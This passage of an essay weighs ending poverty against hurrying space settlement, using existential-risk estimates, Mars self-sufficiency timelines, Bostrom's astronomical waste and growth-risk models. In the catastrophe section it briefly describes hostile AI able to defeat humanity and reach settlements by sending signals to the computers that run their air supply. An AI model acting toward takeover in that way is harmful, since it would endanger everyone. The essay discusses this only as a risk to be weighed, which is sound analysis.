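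Examples from other countries suggest that ending poverty and reaching space are only loosely linked. The Soviet Union put the first person into orbit while it was much poorer than the United States, and India reached Mars with hundreds of millions of people still in poverty. South Korea ended extreme poverty decades ago but did not put a satellite into orbit with an entirely home-built rocket until 2022. A government's desire to go to space seems to matter at least as much as its wealth. Some of China's progress also came from learning what others already knew, and Jones is unsure how much of its research adds to the world's knowledge. If a second country caught up in the same way, more people could build a Moon lander, but landers might not get much better.

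### The long wait

Even if every step works, the benefits come decades later. A child whose life a vaccine saves in 2026 would finish a doctorate in the 2050s. Bell and colleagues found that inventors most often produce their most important patents in their mid-forties, an age she would reach around 2070. Her discoveries would then have to spread to the people who build spacecraft.

How much the delay matters depends on the project. A forty-five-year delay makes the argument useless for the Moon landings that NASA and China are planning for the next few years. It is a reasonable wait for a self-sustaining settlement that may be two centuries away, and more knowledge would help at every later stage.

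The delay is a much bigger problem for strict priority. Suppose that ending poverty takes thirty years, that governments fund no space work in the meantime, and that general technology is then six years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Rocket engineering would still be behind, and much of the knowledge behind it might have been lost. In 2013 NASA engineers took apart an engine from the Apollo Moon rocket to learn how it worked, because many of the people who built it had retired or died and the drawings left out changes made by hand. So if helping the poor speeds up expansion, that is a reason to do it alongside space research, but hardly a reason to stop that research.

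### Why not pay the researchers directly?

Someone who only wanted to reach other planets sooner could look for quicker methods. Greaves and Tarsney mention research on new kinds of propulsion, trial bases on the Moon and Mars, and lobbying governments to give space agencies more money. All of these could start to have an effect within years.

A rough comparison of costs favours hiring researchers directly over ending poverty first. The world spends something like $3 trillion a year on research and development, or about $300,000 per researcher, so 20% more researchers would cost about $600 billion a year. Going by the estimates of Sahoo and colleagues, ending extreme poverty would cost perhaps $500 billion a year at the current poverty line. Even on generous assumptions, that would add only about 11% more researchers, a generation later. A space programme would also hire the people it needs,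 such as specialists in engines and life support, whereas most of the researchers gained by ending poverty would work on other things.

Funding research directly also has a limit. If governments suddenly doubled research budgets, they would mostly bid against one another for the same trained people, and salaries would rise faster than discoveries. Erdil and colleagues warn that doubling the money does not necessarily double the research. In the long run, the main way to get many more researchers is to educate more children. Funding research and educating children therefore work on different timescales, and a patient planner would want some of each.

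Agarwal and Gaule suggest scholarships for exceptionally gifted students from poor countries, and more effort by top universities to recruit them. A few thousand scholarships a year would cost very little compared with ending poverty, so this looks like better value if the aim is only to produce more great scientists.

*The Next Einstein Could Be From Anywhere: Why Developing Country Growth Matters for Progress*, an essay on the Progress Forum, a website for people interested in technological progress, argues that the search for lost talent has to include billions of people in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and that this requires their countries to grow richer. Scholarships help a teenager whom a teacher has already noticed, but not one who left school at ten to look after goats. A growing economy with decent schools reaches her as well. But nobody knows how to make a poor country grow on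 demand, while almost anyone with money can pay for a scholarship.

### If machines do the research

The value of more human researchers also depends on how much of the research AI will do. Jones lists artificial intelligence among the main reasons growth might speed up, because machines could add to or replace the people who produce ideas. AI systems already do some of this work, especially in mathematics and programming. In the research equation, a machine that does a researcher's job counts towards L just as a person does. If AI systems were doing the work of 90 million researchers by 2050, a million more human scientists would add about 1% to the total instead of 10%.

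Human researchers would remain valuable if AI could not do some research tasks. When a project has even one necessary task that still requires people, progress depends on how fast they can do it. An AI system might design a thousand new life-support systems in a day, but engineers would still have to build a few of them and run them for years to see what breaks. Nobody knows which tasks will still require people in thirty years. Any argument that relies on training today's infants as scientists depends on a guess about this, unlike the case for funding engine research next year.

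### Lives in rich and poor countries

The philosopher Nick Beckstead applied this kind of reasoning to saving lives in his 2013 doctoral thesis, one of the founding works of longtermism. He argued that saving a life affects the future through the person's work and ideas. Because people in rich countries are more productive and their countries produce more inventions, he thought it plausible that saving a life there matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He added that by ordinary humanitarian standards, the two are about equally important.

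Critics found the passage shocking. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, has often cited it as a sign of where the view leads, since it seems to recommend moving help from the world's poorest people to its richest. Part of the objection is that valuing a child's life more because she lives near a good university makes her worth depend on what others can get out of her.

Beckstead's claim is qualified by "other things being equal", but the costs of saving a life differ greatly. GiveWell's best programmes save a life for about $5,000, while American safety regulations often cost millions of dollars for each life they save. At $5 million per life, the American cost would be a thousand times as high. North America has about 35 times as many researchers per person as Sub-Saharan Africa. Even if research were all that mattered, a dollar spent on saving lives in Africa would therefore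 produce nearly 30 times as many future researchers as a dollar spent on saving lives in the US. This estimate assumes that the children saved would be typical of their regions and leaves out the better equipment that American scientists work with, but those corrections would together have to be nearly thirtyfold to reverse the result.

His reasoning weakens the case for ending poverty first even more when the alternative is funding science in a rich country, because that doesn't cost a thousand times as much as educating scientists in a poor one. Someone who values helping the poor only because it speeds up expansion would have to stop whenever funding a laboratory in California would speed it up more. Most people who want to end poverty would reject that condition, since they want a child in Congo to live whether or not she becomes a scientist.

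## Would a settlement protect humanity soon enough to justify hurrying?

Anyone who proposes to settle space later assumes that people will still be around to do it. The best reason some advocates give for expanding first is that humanity could die out before then.

Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, argued in a 2019 article, "Self-Preservation Should Be Humankind's First Ethical Priority", that people need to settle space quickly. As far as we know, only humans think about right and wrong, so without them there would be no morality. Green concludes that their most basic duty is to avoid extinction, and that they must settle other worlds to make it less likely. Some people think humanity deserves to die out and should leave other planets alone. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why we Should Terraform the Galaxy*, Green calls this a "necrotic ideology".

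*Now Is the Time to Colonize Mars, Elon Musk Says* (2015) reports a speech in which Musk said that people had a chance to carry life to another planet for the first time in Earth's history. The chance might last a long time or a short one, so he thought it wise "to make life multiplanetary while we can". He gave a similar reason for turning to the Moon in February 2026. Reuters' *SpaceX Backburners Mars Expedition for Self-Growing Moon City* (2026) reports that he wrote that the "overriding priority is securing the future of civilization" and that the Moon is faster.

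J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, attached numbers to this kind of worry in 1993. Suppose you come across something at a random moment in its existence and know only its age, a. Then

chance that it lasts at least another t years = a ÷ (a + t)

By Gott's reasoning, something that has lasted ten years has an even chance of lasting ten more. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so the same reasoning gives a 95% chance that they will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Crewed spaceflight is much younger and will probably end much sooner by this reasoning, so Gott urged people to settle Mars while they still could.

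The British physicist Stephen Hawking argued in 2016 that the chance of a disaster on Earth in any one year may be low, but that it adds up to a near certainty over the next thousand or ten thousand years. A year later he said that people needed to leave within a century.

Green's first step is open to challenge. In his textbook *Space Ethics*, he argues that it is incoherent to want humanity to die out for ethical reasons, because that would remove ethics from the universe. Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, replies with a story about an astronaut, Bea, stranded alone on a planet full of life. Its gentle, intelligent, lobster-like animals befriend her, but they have no concept of right or wrong. Bea discovers that her brain waves are killing them and chooses to die so that they can live. Her choice is coherent, even though it leaves the planet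 without any moral beings.

The story does answer the charge of incoherence. Stoner goes much further and argues that humans on Earth are in Bea's position, so they should prefer to die out sooner. Few people will agree, since humans can reduce the harm they do to other species without dying out, though he doubts they will. A milder doubt matters more to the question of what to do first. Someone can agree with Green that survival is the first duty and still think building a city on Mars is a poor way to fulfil it.

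### What a backup would have to do

Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, sets out the argument for space settlement as insurance. A catastrophe can end humanity only if it reaches every group of people. That is much less likely if some groups live so far apart that a disaster in one need not strike the others. Space settlement would create such groups.

For this to work, three things have to be true of the same disaster:

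1. It kills everyone on Earth, or leaves too few people to rebuild, but spares the settlement.
2. The settlement can live without supplies from Earth, permanently.
3. The settlement has reached that point before the disaster happens.

A settlement that met all three conditions would still save only the settlers and their descendants, not anybody on Earth. Preventing an engineered pandemic would save eight billion people as well as the future of the species.

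### Five catastrophes

The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, then a philosopher at Oxford. He puts the total chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked two groups for the chance of human extinction by 2100: specialists in each danger, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. It defined extinction as a population below 5,000.

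| Catastrophe | Ord, next 100 years | Specialists, by 2100 | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Would it spare a self-sustaining Mars settlement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 0.0001% | – | – | Yes |
| Supervolcano | 0.01% | – | – | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | Probably, if the settlers stayed out of it |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 1% | 0.01% | Probably |
| Hostile AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | Probably not |

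Ord's figures are not quite comparable with the others, because he includes any permanent collapse as well as extinction. All the figures are educated guesses except those for asteroids and volcanoes, which rest on physical records. The figures are also several years old, and AI in particular has changed a great deal since.

Asteroids are the favourite example of people who want a second home for humanity, but they are among the threats least likely to make one necessary. Astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across, and none of them will hit Earth in the next century. The one that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres wide. Stoner, in a passage that Gottlieb quotes, jokes that the dinosaurs lacked blankets, not a space programme. With stored food and heating, people could probably survive a similar impact somewhere on Earth. They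 can also try to push an asteroid aside without living in space. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour.

**Supervolcanoes** are harder to deal with, since nobody knows how to stop one. The largest eruptions throw so much sulphur into the upper air that they dim the Sun and could ruin harvests for several years. They happen roughly once every 17,000 years, so humans have probably lived through a dozen or more, including Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. The next one would not affect a settlement on Mars, but a few years of stored food would also get many people on Earth through it.

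**Nuclear war** could be worse. A 2022 study estimated that soot from burning cities after a full war between the United States and Russia would block so much sunlight that more than five billion people would starve, leaving perhaps three billion alive. Stoner thinks settlers would take war with them. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), Gottlieb replies that a war on Earth need not break out on Mars too. He is right, but he also expects the first settlements to be extensions of countries on Earth, so a war between those countries could spread to them. A sealed habitat is also easy to destroy. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022), which proposes a library on the Moon to help survivors rebuild, recommends an international project for this reason.

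Even a badly damaged Earth would be a much better place to live than Mars, because it would still have breathable air, normal gravity, oceans and soil. People skilled enough to live on Mars without help could live more easily in a sealed shelter in Patagonia, and their grandchildren could walk outside.

Engineered pandemics provide the best case for a settlement. Someone designing a germ could combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, such as a long period without symptoms and a very high death rate. The journey to Mars takes six to nine months, long enough for symptoms of most infections to appear before landing. The Moon is only three days away, so a lunar city with regular visitors would be much more exposed. The case for a settlement is strongest if the germ persists in the environment. In 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules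 would be reversed versions of those in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could spread through soil and water, infecting plants and animals as well as people. Waiting in a bunker might not help, since the danger might never go away.

**Hostile AI** is the largest risk on Ord's list and the one that distance protects against least. Ord thinks an AI system powerful enough to defeat everyone on Earth would probably reach the settlements too. It could send spacecraft, or just send signals to the computers that run a settlement's air supply. Gottlieb accepts this but says it shows only that settlement cannot remove every risk, which nobody had claimed. That is a fair defence of settling space eventually, but Ord's point does much more damage to the claim that settlement is urgent, because the people who most fear for this century mostly fear AI.

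The four dangers that Mars would probably escape add up to about 3.4% on Ord's figures, almost all of it from engineered pandemics. On the superforecasters' figures they add up to about 0.1%, mostly from nuclear war. A perfect settlement that was ready today would therefore cut Ord's total from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 8. If it also survived every other danger on his longer list except AI, the total would be about 1 in 10, his figure for AI alone. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that settling space is unlikely to push the risk of extinction low enough to support longtermism. *Space settlement and the time of perils* disputes his view, but these figures support it for a settlement confined to the solar system.

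### Dangers that settlement would add

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks ambitious expansion into space would create more danger than it removed. He argues that it would create new theatres of war, strengthen tyrants and weaken the rules on dangerous technology. He also points out that anyone able to steer an asteroid away from Earth could steer one towards it.

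Gottlieb answers that settlements around the solar system would let people intercept more asteroids, faster, so the total risk from impacts might fall even if deliberate strikes became possible. But if the natural risk is 1 in a million per century, better defences can reduce it by at most 1 in a million. A 1 in 100,000 chance that some future government or settlement would use an asteroid as a weapon would add ten times as much risk.

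Gottlieb's reply is stronger on the rules about AI. Deudney fears that distant settlers would abandon these rules, and Gottlieb replies that hostile AI would threaten the settlers wherever they lived, so they would have no reason to feel safe. He also suggests that isolated laboratories in space could make some dangerous research safer. That might well be true of research on germs, but only if the laboratories were also isolated from the settlements.

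### How soon could a settlement live without Earth?

Estimates of how many people a settlement would need range from about a hundred to a million, because they measure different things. In 2020 the French engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that 110 people could survive on Mars if they shared their work efficiently and made only simple things. The astronomer Chris Impey suggests a minimum of 5,000 for a settlement that has to replenish its own population over the long term. Musk's figure of a million is closer to what a modern industrial society needs. Making computer chips, antibiotics and pressure seals takes thousands of specialised trades, and people on Mars would die without some of these products.

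Fortune (2016) reported Musk's hope of a self-sustaining colony of up to a million people 40 to 100 years after the first settlers set off. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient journey once every 26 months, or about 46 times in a century. Moving a million people in a hundred years would take about 22,000 passengers each time, or more than 200 ships if each carries a hundred people. Births on Mars would reduce that number, but cargo would require additional ships.

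A Martian settlement could take a century just to become able to feed itself. The planetary scientists Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt modelled how a growing settlement might do so with crops, insects and meat grown from cells. Gottlieb uses their work to estimate that a colony would need at least a hundred years before it could feed a million people. He treats food as a minimal test, since a colony that could feed itself might still depend on Earth for medicines and machinery. His estimate has grown longer since 2019, when he wrote that a self-sufficient colony would take "likely decades".

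Experience so far gives reason for caution. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a giant greenhouse in Arizona with its own farmland. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and after sixteen months oxygen was so low that the managers had to pump more in, which nobody could have done on Mars. The International Space Station now recycles about 98% of its water, but all of its spare parts and practically all of its food still come from Earth.

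Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children on Mars, where gravity is 38% of Earth's. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* says the whole plan depends on the untested assumption that they can. Gottlieb suggests that if pregnancy failed in low gravity, settlers could build a rotating station above Mars that simulated Earth's gravity. That might work, but the colony's survival would then depend on one more complicated machine that its people had to maintain by themselves.

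The Moon is quicker to reach, which is Musk's reason for going there first, but it would make a worse backup. Gottlieb lists Mars's advantages: a day of just over 24 hours, a thin atmosphere that blocks some radiation, and plenty of ice. A lunar day lasts about four weeks, and the temperature swings by about 300 °C between day and night. The Moon also has very little carbon or nitrogen, which plants and people need. A city there might help with the later move to Mars, but it would depend on supplies from Earth for a long time.

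*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) points out that colonies on Mars will not protect humanity as long as they depend on Earth. If the first settlers landed in the 2040s and needed a century to become self-sufficient, the protection would begin around 2140, after the period covered by Ord's 1 in 6 risk estimate. Musk said in 2015 that he did not expect to live to see a self-sustaining settlement. Hawking, who is often quoted in favour of leaving quickly, also said that there would be no self-sustaining colonies for at least a hundred years, "so we have to be very careful in this period".

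If the next few decades are unusually dangerous, a settlement that takes a century to establish will come too late to help. If the danger continues at about the same level for centuries, a settlement would be useful, but there is no special reason to start now. Gottlieb writes that people who think we live at an especially critical time have extra reason to invest in settlement at once, but the shorter the dangerous period, the less a settlement begun now can do about it.

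### Refuges on Earth

Someone who wanted a backup for humanity quickly could build one on Earth. Slate Star Codex's *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) treats closed refuges on Earth and colonies in space as two versions of the same idea, in which a few thousand people survive in a self-sufficient bubble. There are already rough precedents on Earth. Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population. American Samoa closed its harbours during the influenza pandemic of 1918 and had no deaths from it, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

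Even at a million dollars per person, a refuge on Earth for 5,000 people would cost $5 billion, about a fifth of NASA's yearly budget. Builders could finish it in years, and if something broke during a test, the people inside could leave. A million fares to Mars would cost $200 billion at Musk's target price, not including the cost of building the settlement.

Gottlieb replies that the real alternative to Mars would be a massive series of bunkers stocked for thousands of years, which makes the choice harder. But hardly any of the catastrophes above would require bunkers like that. The sky would clear within about a decade after a nuclear war, and sooner after most eruptions. The exception is a germ that settles permanently into the environment, and a distant colony would protect people better against it.

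His other answer is that researchers have questioned how much refuges would help, and he cites a 2015 article by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Beckstead argues that a refuge matters only in a disaster that kills everybody outside it and nobody inside. Most disasters would either leave survivors elsewhere, such as submarine crews and people in remote places, or kill the people in the refuge too. That is a good reason not to expect much from bunkers, and it also applies to Mars. A settlement there would matter only in a narrow range of disasters, though distance makes that range somewhat wider than for a bunker.

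### Could the window close?

Musk's argument about the window survives some of these objections because it does not depend on a settlement being ready in time for any particular disaster. He argues that people may lose the ability to start building a settlement. This has partly happened before. The last astronauts to walk on the Moon left in December 1972, and no one has landed since. Gottlieb cites Nixon's cancellation of Apollo as an example of how support for long projects fades when governments change.

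A settlement, though, needs supplies from Earth until it can survive alone. Suppose that takes a century, and the choice is between starting now and starting in thirty years. If Earth can send ships for only another fifty years, settlers who start now will lose their supplies and die on Mars. If it can send them for another two centuries, a settlement started in thirty years will also succeed. Starting now makes the difference only if the ships stop between 100 and 130 years from now.

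Gott's formula gives a rough estimate of how likely spaceflight is to last long enough. People have been flying in space for 65 years, so the chance that they will continue for at least another century is 65 ÷ 165, or 39%. The chance that they will continue for at least another 130 years is 65 ÷ 195, or 33%. Waiting thirty years would therefore lower the chance of finishing a settlement by about six percentage points. This is a real loss for anyone who thinks settlement is extremely valuable, but a 33% chance would remain. The formula uses only the age of spaceflight, so it ignores that governments and companies now spend more on it than they used to.

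If humanity loses the opportunity to settle space, it can regain it later. Engineers had to relearn much of what Apollo's builders knew, but they now have better computers and reusable rockets. The loss would be permanent only if civilisation collapsed and could not recover, so the question is again how to prevent catastrophes.

### A duty with no deadline

In his 2011 case for a duty to explore space, Schwartz relied partly on the danger from asteroids and partly on the fact that the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. In *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, Schwartz (2020) accepts an obligation in principle to settle space for humanity's long-term survival, but denies that there is any hurry. He expects settlements to be ineffective at protecting humanity for the foreseeable future, so he thinks scientific exploration should come first.

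Schwartz also worries that settlers and their children might have no way to leave or to refuse bad working conditions, and he says that settlement would be wrong if it reduced people's freedom to decide whether to have children. It is easy to imagine that happening in a colony of 5,000 people that must keep up its numbers to preserve the species. Gottlieb accepts that settlers will have fewer liberties but says that Earth may be the wrong standard to judge them by. This might be an adequate answer for adults who volunteer, but their children will not have chosen to live there.

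Gottlieb's best reply to the charge of needless hurry is that long projects have to begin early. If astronomers discovered an asteroid on course for Earth, it would be too late to begin a colony. Ćirković makes a related point with a parable in which a sceptic warns our ancestors in East Africa that they would face new diseases and predators elsewhere, and that most of the places they reached would be worse than home. The sceptic would have been right about nearly all of that, yet staying might have deprived the species of its future. But those migrants could breathe wherever they went and find food as they walked, so small groups could set out with very little and without advance funding.

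Finishing a Mars colony a decade sooner would reduce the risk of losing humanity by about 1 in 1,000 if the dangers stayed at today's level. This estimate combines Ord's figures, which put the four dangers that Mars would probably escape at about 0.34% per decade, with Gottlieb's 30% chance that a colony succeeds. Gottlieb calls that chance conservative but does not derive it. On the superforecasters' figures, the reduction would be about 1 in 30,000. Even that could be worth a lot if humanity's whole future is at stake. But Baum (2016), who agrees that space has room for vastly more good than Earth does, concludes that people should now put less effort into colonies and more into preventing catastrophes. The same money might reduce the risk of a pandemic by more, and it would do so this decade, when a colony could not help.

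The argument for an early start also does little to show which work should come first. Rockets improve with time, and Gottlieb notes that launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9 cost about a twentieth as much as on the space shuttle, so a government that had begun shipping settlers in 1990 would have paid far more for launches than one that waited. The biological research is harder to speed up. Nobody has raised even a few generations of mice in Martian gravity, or kept a sealed habitat running for twenty years without help. Both experiments would take a long time however much money was available, but they would cost very little compared with a colony. Someone who wants a settlement by 2200 has good reason to begin them now, and no reason yet to send families to Mars.

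## What is lost if expansion waits?

Starting a space settlement early might still be worthwhile even if it would come too late to protect anyone from this century's dangers. Stars burn their fuel and galaxies drift apart whether or not anyone uses them, so a civilisation that sets out later has less time and can reach less of the universe. The loss from delay is the value forgone when expansion starts later but still happens. This loss is very large when counted in lives but very small as a share of the future's total value, so quoting only one of these figures can make waiting seem either terrible or harmless.

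### Ten trillion lives a second

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made the best-known estimate. He imagined people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large gathering of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It has about 10^13 stars, or ten trillion. If an average star could support 10^10 people, or ten billion, then 10^23 people could be alive at once. A person who lives for a century lives for about 3.2 billion seconds, so the number of lives that fit into each second is

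10^23 ÷ (3.2 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^13

Bostrom rounds this down to over ten trillion people who would never exist if settlers reached every star one second later and the stars still burned out at the same time. Even the rounded figure is more than eighty times the roughly 120 billion people born so far.

This is his lower estimate. For the higher one, he assumed that people would use the energy of stars to power computers running simulated minds, which raises the loss to about 10^29 lives a second.

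Bostrom's figure of ten billion people per star is an assumption. Most stars are dim red dwarfs, and few may have a planet where people could live in the open, so nearly everyone would need an artificial habitat. Bostrom reasonably thought the exact numbers mattered less than their rough size. Even if his lower estimate were a thousand times too high, ten billion potential lives would be lost for each second of delay, more than the number of people alive today.

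The toll of poverty looks tiny next to such numbers. At the 2024 rate, child deaths would take two million years to reach ten trillion. But the comparison treats a person who is never born like a child who dies, which many people reject, and Bostrom reasons differently under person-affecting views. Even on the total view, he did not conclude that people should hurry into space.

### When waiting is worth it

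Bostrom argued that the chance of ever settling the galaxies matters far more than when settlement begins. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the starting date by only years or decades. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

A simple formula shows where such a figure comes from:

expected value = P × (T − d) × v

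If every year is worth the same, delaying expansion loses a fraction of its value equal to the delay divided by the number of years available if people start now. A short delay is therefore worth it if it raises the chance that people ever expand by a larger fraction than that. If waiting lowers that chance, the lower chance adds to the loss from the delay.

Bostrom's figure of ten million years is 1% of a billion, so it fits a T of about a billion years when P is close to 1. A century's delay then loses one ten-millionth of the total. If the delay also cut the chance of ever expanding by one in a million, that reduction would lose ten times as much as the delay itself.

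How much a delay matters compared with the risk of extinction depends on how long humanity could last. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord uses the example of a million years, the lifespan of a typical species. He finds that starting expansion a year earlier would be worth about as much as improving humanity's chance of survival by one in a million, and he thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. Bringing all progress forward by a year might take about a year's work by everyone alive.

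| Delay | Share lost if humanity could last a million years | Share lost if it could last a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 30 years | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 33 million |
| 100 years | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose governments spend thirty years ending extreme poverty, which delays space settlement by thirty years but leaves it just as likely to happen. On the billion-year horizon, the delay loses one part in 33 million of what humanity could achieve. Many people would gladly accept that loss to end extreme poverty, so the rule favours waiting if the odds stay the same.

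A strict believer in the total view can't dismiss the loss so easily. On Bostrom's lower figures, a billion years would hold about 10^30 lives, so a thirty-year delay, one part in 33 million of that time, would lose about 3 × 10^22 lives, far more than poverty has ever taken. But she has to care even more about the chance of ever expanding, because any large policy probably raises or lowers it by more than one part in 33 million.

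The rule supports expanding sooner if waiting could mean that people never go. By Gott's formula, a thirty-year wait lowers the chance of finishing a settlement by about six percentage points. Most failures to finish one would only mean a longer delay, but if one in a thousand were permanent, the chance of ever expanding would fall by 6 in 100,000. That loss would be about 2,000 times as large as the loss from the thirty-year delay itself.

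People might also survive for hundreds of millions of years and choose to stay on Earth. Greaves and Tarsney note that this would be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense common among longtermists, because humanity would have achieved only a tiny fraction of its potential. To prevent it, they suggest supporting favourable portrayals of space settlement and writing laws that make settlement attractive to every country. These measures would cost little, so the danger of never leaving Earth is a better argument for maintaining a modest space programme than for a crash programme to reach Mars.

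Delay does more harm if a settlement would protect humanity. On Ord's risk figures, delaying a Mars colony by ten years adds 1 in 1,000 to the danger, which is 100,000 times the loss from the delay alone on the billion-year horizon. On the superforecasters' figures, it adds 1 in 30,000, which is still thousands of times that loss. Safety is therefore a much stronger argument for hurrying than wasted starlight.

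### Galaxies out of reach

Waiting also shrinks the part of the universe that people could ever reach, because the expansion of space is speeding up. Galaxies beyond a certain distance recede so fast that even light sent from Earth today would never reach them. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts this boundary at 16.5 billion light-years away, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it.

The boundary of the region we could still reach moves inward by about one light-year every year relative to the galaxies. The region's radius is about 16.5 billion light-years, and volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year.

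| If people set out after | Share of today's reachable galaxies out of reach, by Ord's estimates |
|---|---|
| a million years | 1 in 5,000 |
| ten million years | 1 in 500 |
| a hundred million years | 1 in 50 |
| a billion years | a fifth |
| ten billion years | four fifths |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 in our own group |

Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really". Waiting a century would lose about 1 in 50 million of the reachable galaxies. Over a billion-year horizon, the lost time is a larger loss, at 1 in 10 million. But some small stars will burn for trillions of years, so the true horizon may be much longer. In that case the galaxies would be the larger part of the loss, and the total would still be tiny.

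A slightly better start would make up for this. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or improved what people did in each galaxy by that much. A ship that leaves a century later but flies 1% faster overtakes the earlier ship after about 10,000 years. The Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, is about 50 million light-years away. If the earlier ship flew at a tenth of the speed of light, it would take 500 million years to get there, and the later ship would arrive almost 5 million years before it. Speed also determines how far people can ever go. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at nearly full light speed.

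Ord's figures assume that the universe's expansion will keep speeding up, as the standard theory predicts, though he cautions that this is not settled. Since 2024 the DESI survey, which maps millions of galaxies, has found hints that whatever drives the acceleration is weakening. If the expansion stopped accelerating, humanity would probably lose even less by waiting.

### If progress brings the end closer

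Bostrom's and Ord's estimates of delay assume that natural processes set the deadline. Humans could also bring about their own end, in which case it isn't clear that expanding sooner is better. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord imagines a burst of effort that puts science, technology, the economy and moral attitudes a year ahead of where they would have been.

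Suppose a year of humanity's life is worth 1 unit now and will be worth 10 in humanity's last year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because an asteroid hits, then reaching every later stage a year sooner replaces a year worth 1 with another year worth 10, a gain of 9.

The end might instead come soon after some particular invention, such as a weapon that is easier to make than a nuclear bomb and more destructive. Moving progress forward by a year then brings the end forward too, so humanity loses a year worth 1 and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, which gets you to the best songs sooner but means you hear one song fewer.

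Besides asteroids, he lists supervolcanoes and the Sun burning out as ends with a fixed date. Ends that progress could bring forward include nuclear war, using up resources too early, and a slow decline into bureaucracy or decadence. He insists that he isn't arguing against progress, and he does not say which kind of end is more likely. But his risk estimates for the next century put engineered pandemics and AI far above asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests that the ends progress could bring forward are more likely.

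Delaying expansion into space could even be good. If humanity will destroy itself a set number of years after reaching some technology, a generation that puts off that technology to feed people adds thirty years to human history. But it is hard to know whether a slower space programme would delay the dangerous technology at all, since biologists could go on learning to design germs after engineers stopped building rockets.

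Ending extreme poverty also differs from the kind of progress Ord describes. It mostly spreads vaccines, schools and farming methods that already exist, so it would hardly speed up the invention of new weapons, at least until the children it helped were old enough to do research. Ord uses the term "differential progress" for speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others. He is open to arguments for it, and he thinks it might mean advancing institutions and morals while perhaps even delaying some science.

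Speeding up or delaying progress by a year gains or loses roughly a year's worth of value, however long humanity lasts, but a change in the chance of survival matters more the longer the future could be. So growth's effect on survival matters much more than when anything happens.

### Would a richer world be safer?

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that as people grow richer, extra goods matter less to them, but staying alive matters just as much. At some point a society will therefore "pivot to safety" and accept slower growth in exchange for better odds of survival. Faster growth could reduce the total danger by bringing that point sooner, even if each year until then is riskier.

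In a 2020 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner modeled the effect of stagnation and found that even a short period of it would substantially reduce humanity's chances of long-term survival. The later version, written with the economist Philip Trammell (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), begins with an argument that doesn't depend on wealth. If the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is, people have to pass through every dangerous level to reach a safer one, and moving faster means spending less time at each. If technology never becomes safe, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed. Stopping is the worst choice when the current level is already dangerous, because the risk then continues forever.

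They then add a planner who chooses how much of society's possible consumption to give up for safety:

consumption = A × x

yearly risk = k × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, and k sets the scale. x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, so x = 0.8 means they give up a fifth of it for safety, through spending or bans on risky products. α (alpha) is how strongly technology raises risk, and β (beta) is how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. The model requires β to be larger than α, so a society could reduce risk by holding its consumption constant and putting all of its new wealth into safety.

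At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and every extra meal counts, so risk rises with technology. Once people are richer, an extra dollar does less good and the future is worth more, so the planner begins to spend on safety. Risk then peaks and falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which inequality or pollution rises and then falls as a country develops.

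Whether risk falls fast enough for humanity to survive depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If utility is logarithmic, risk falls so slowly that a catastrophe is eventually certain. If the benefit shrinks faster, as with u = −1/c, where c is consumption, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

The example starts in 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear bomb. In the model, the risk to humanity's survival is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around the middle of this century, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the break-even rule with a billion-year horizon, that gain would justify delaying expansion by about 11 million years. If the model is right, growth's effect on safety matters about a million times as much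 as starting to expand ten years sooner.

In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and could easily be high, because dangerous technologies already exist and zero growth would not be safe.

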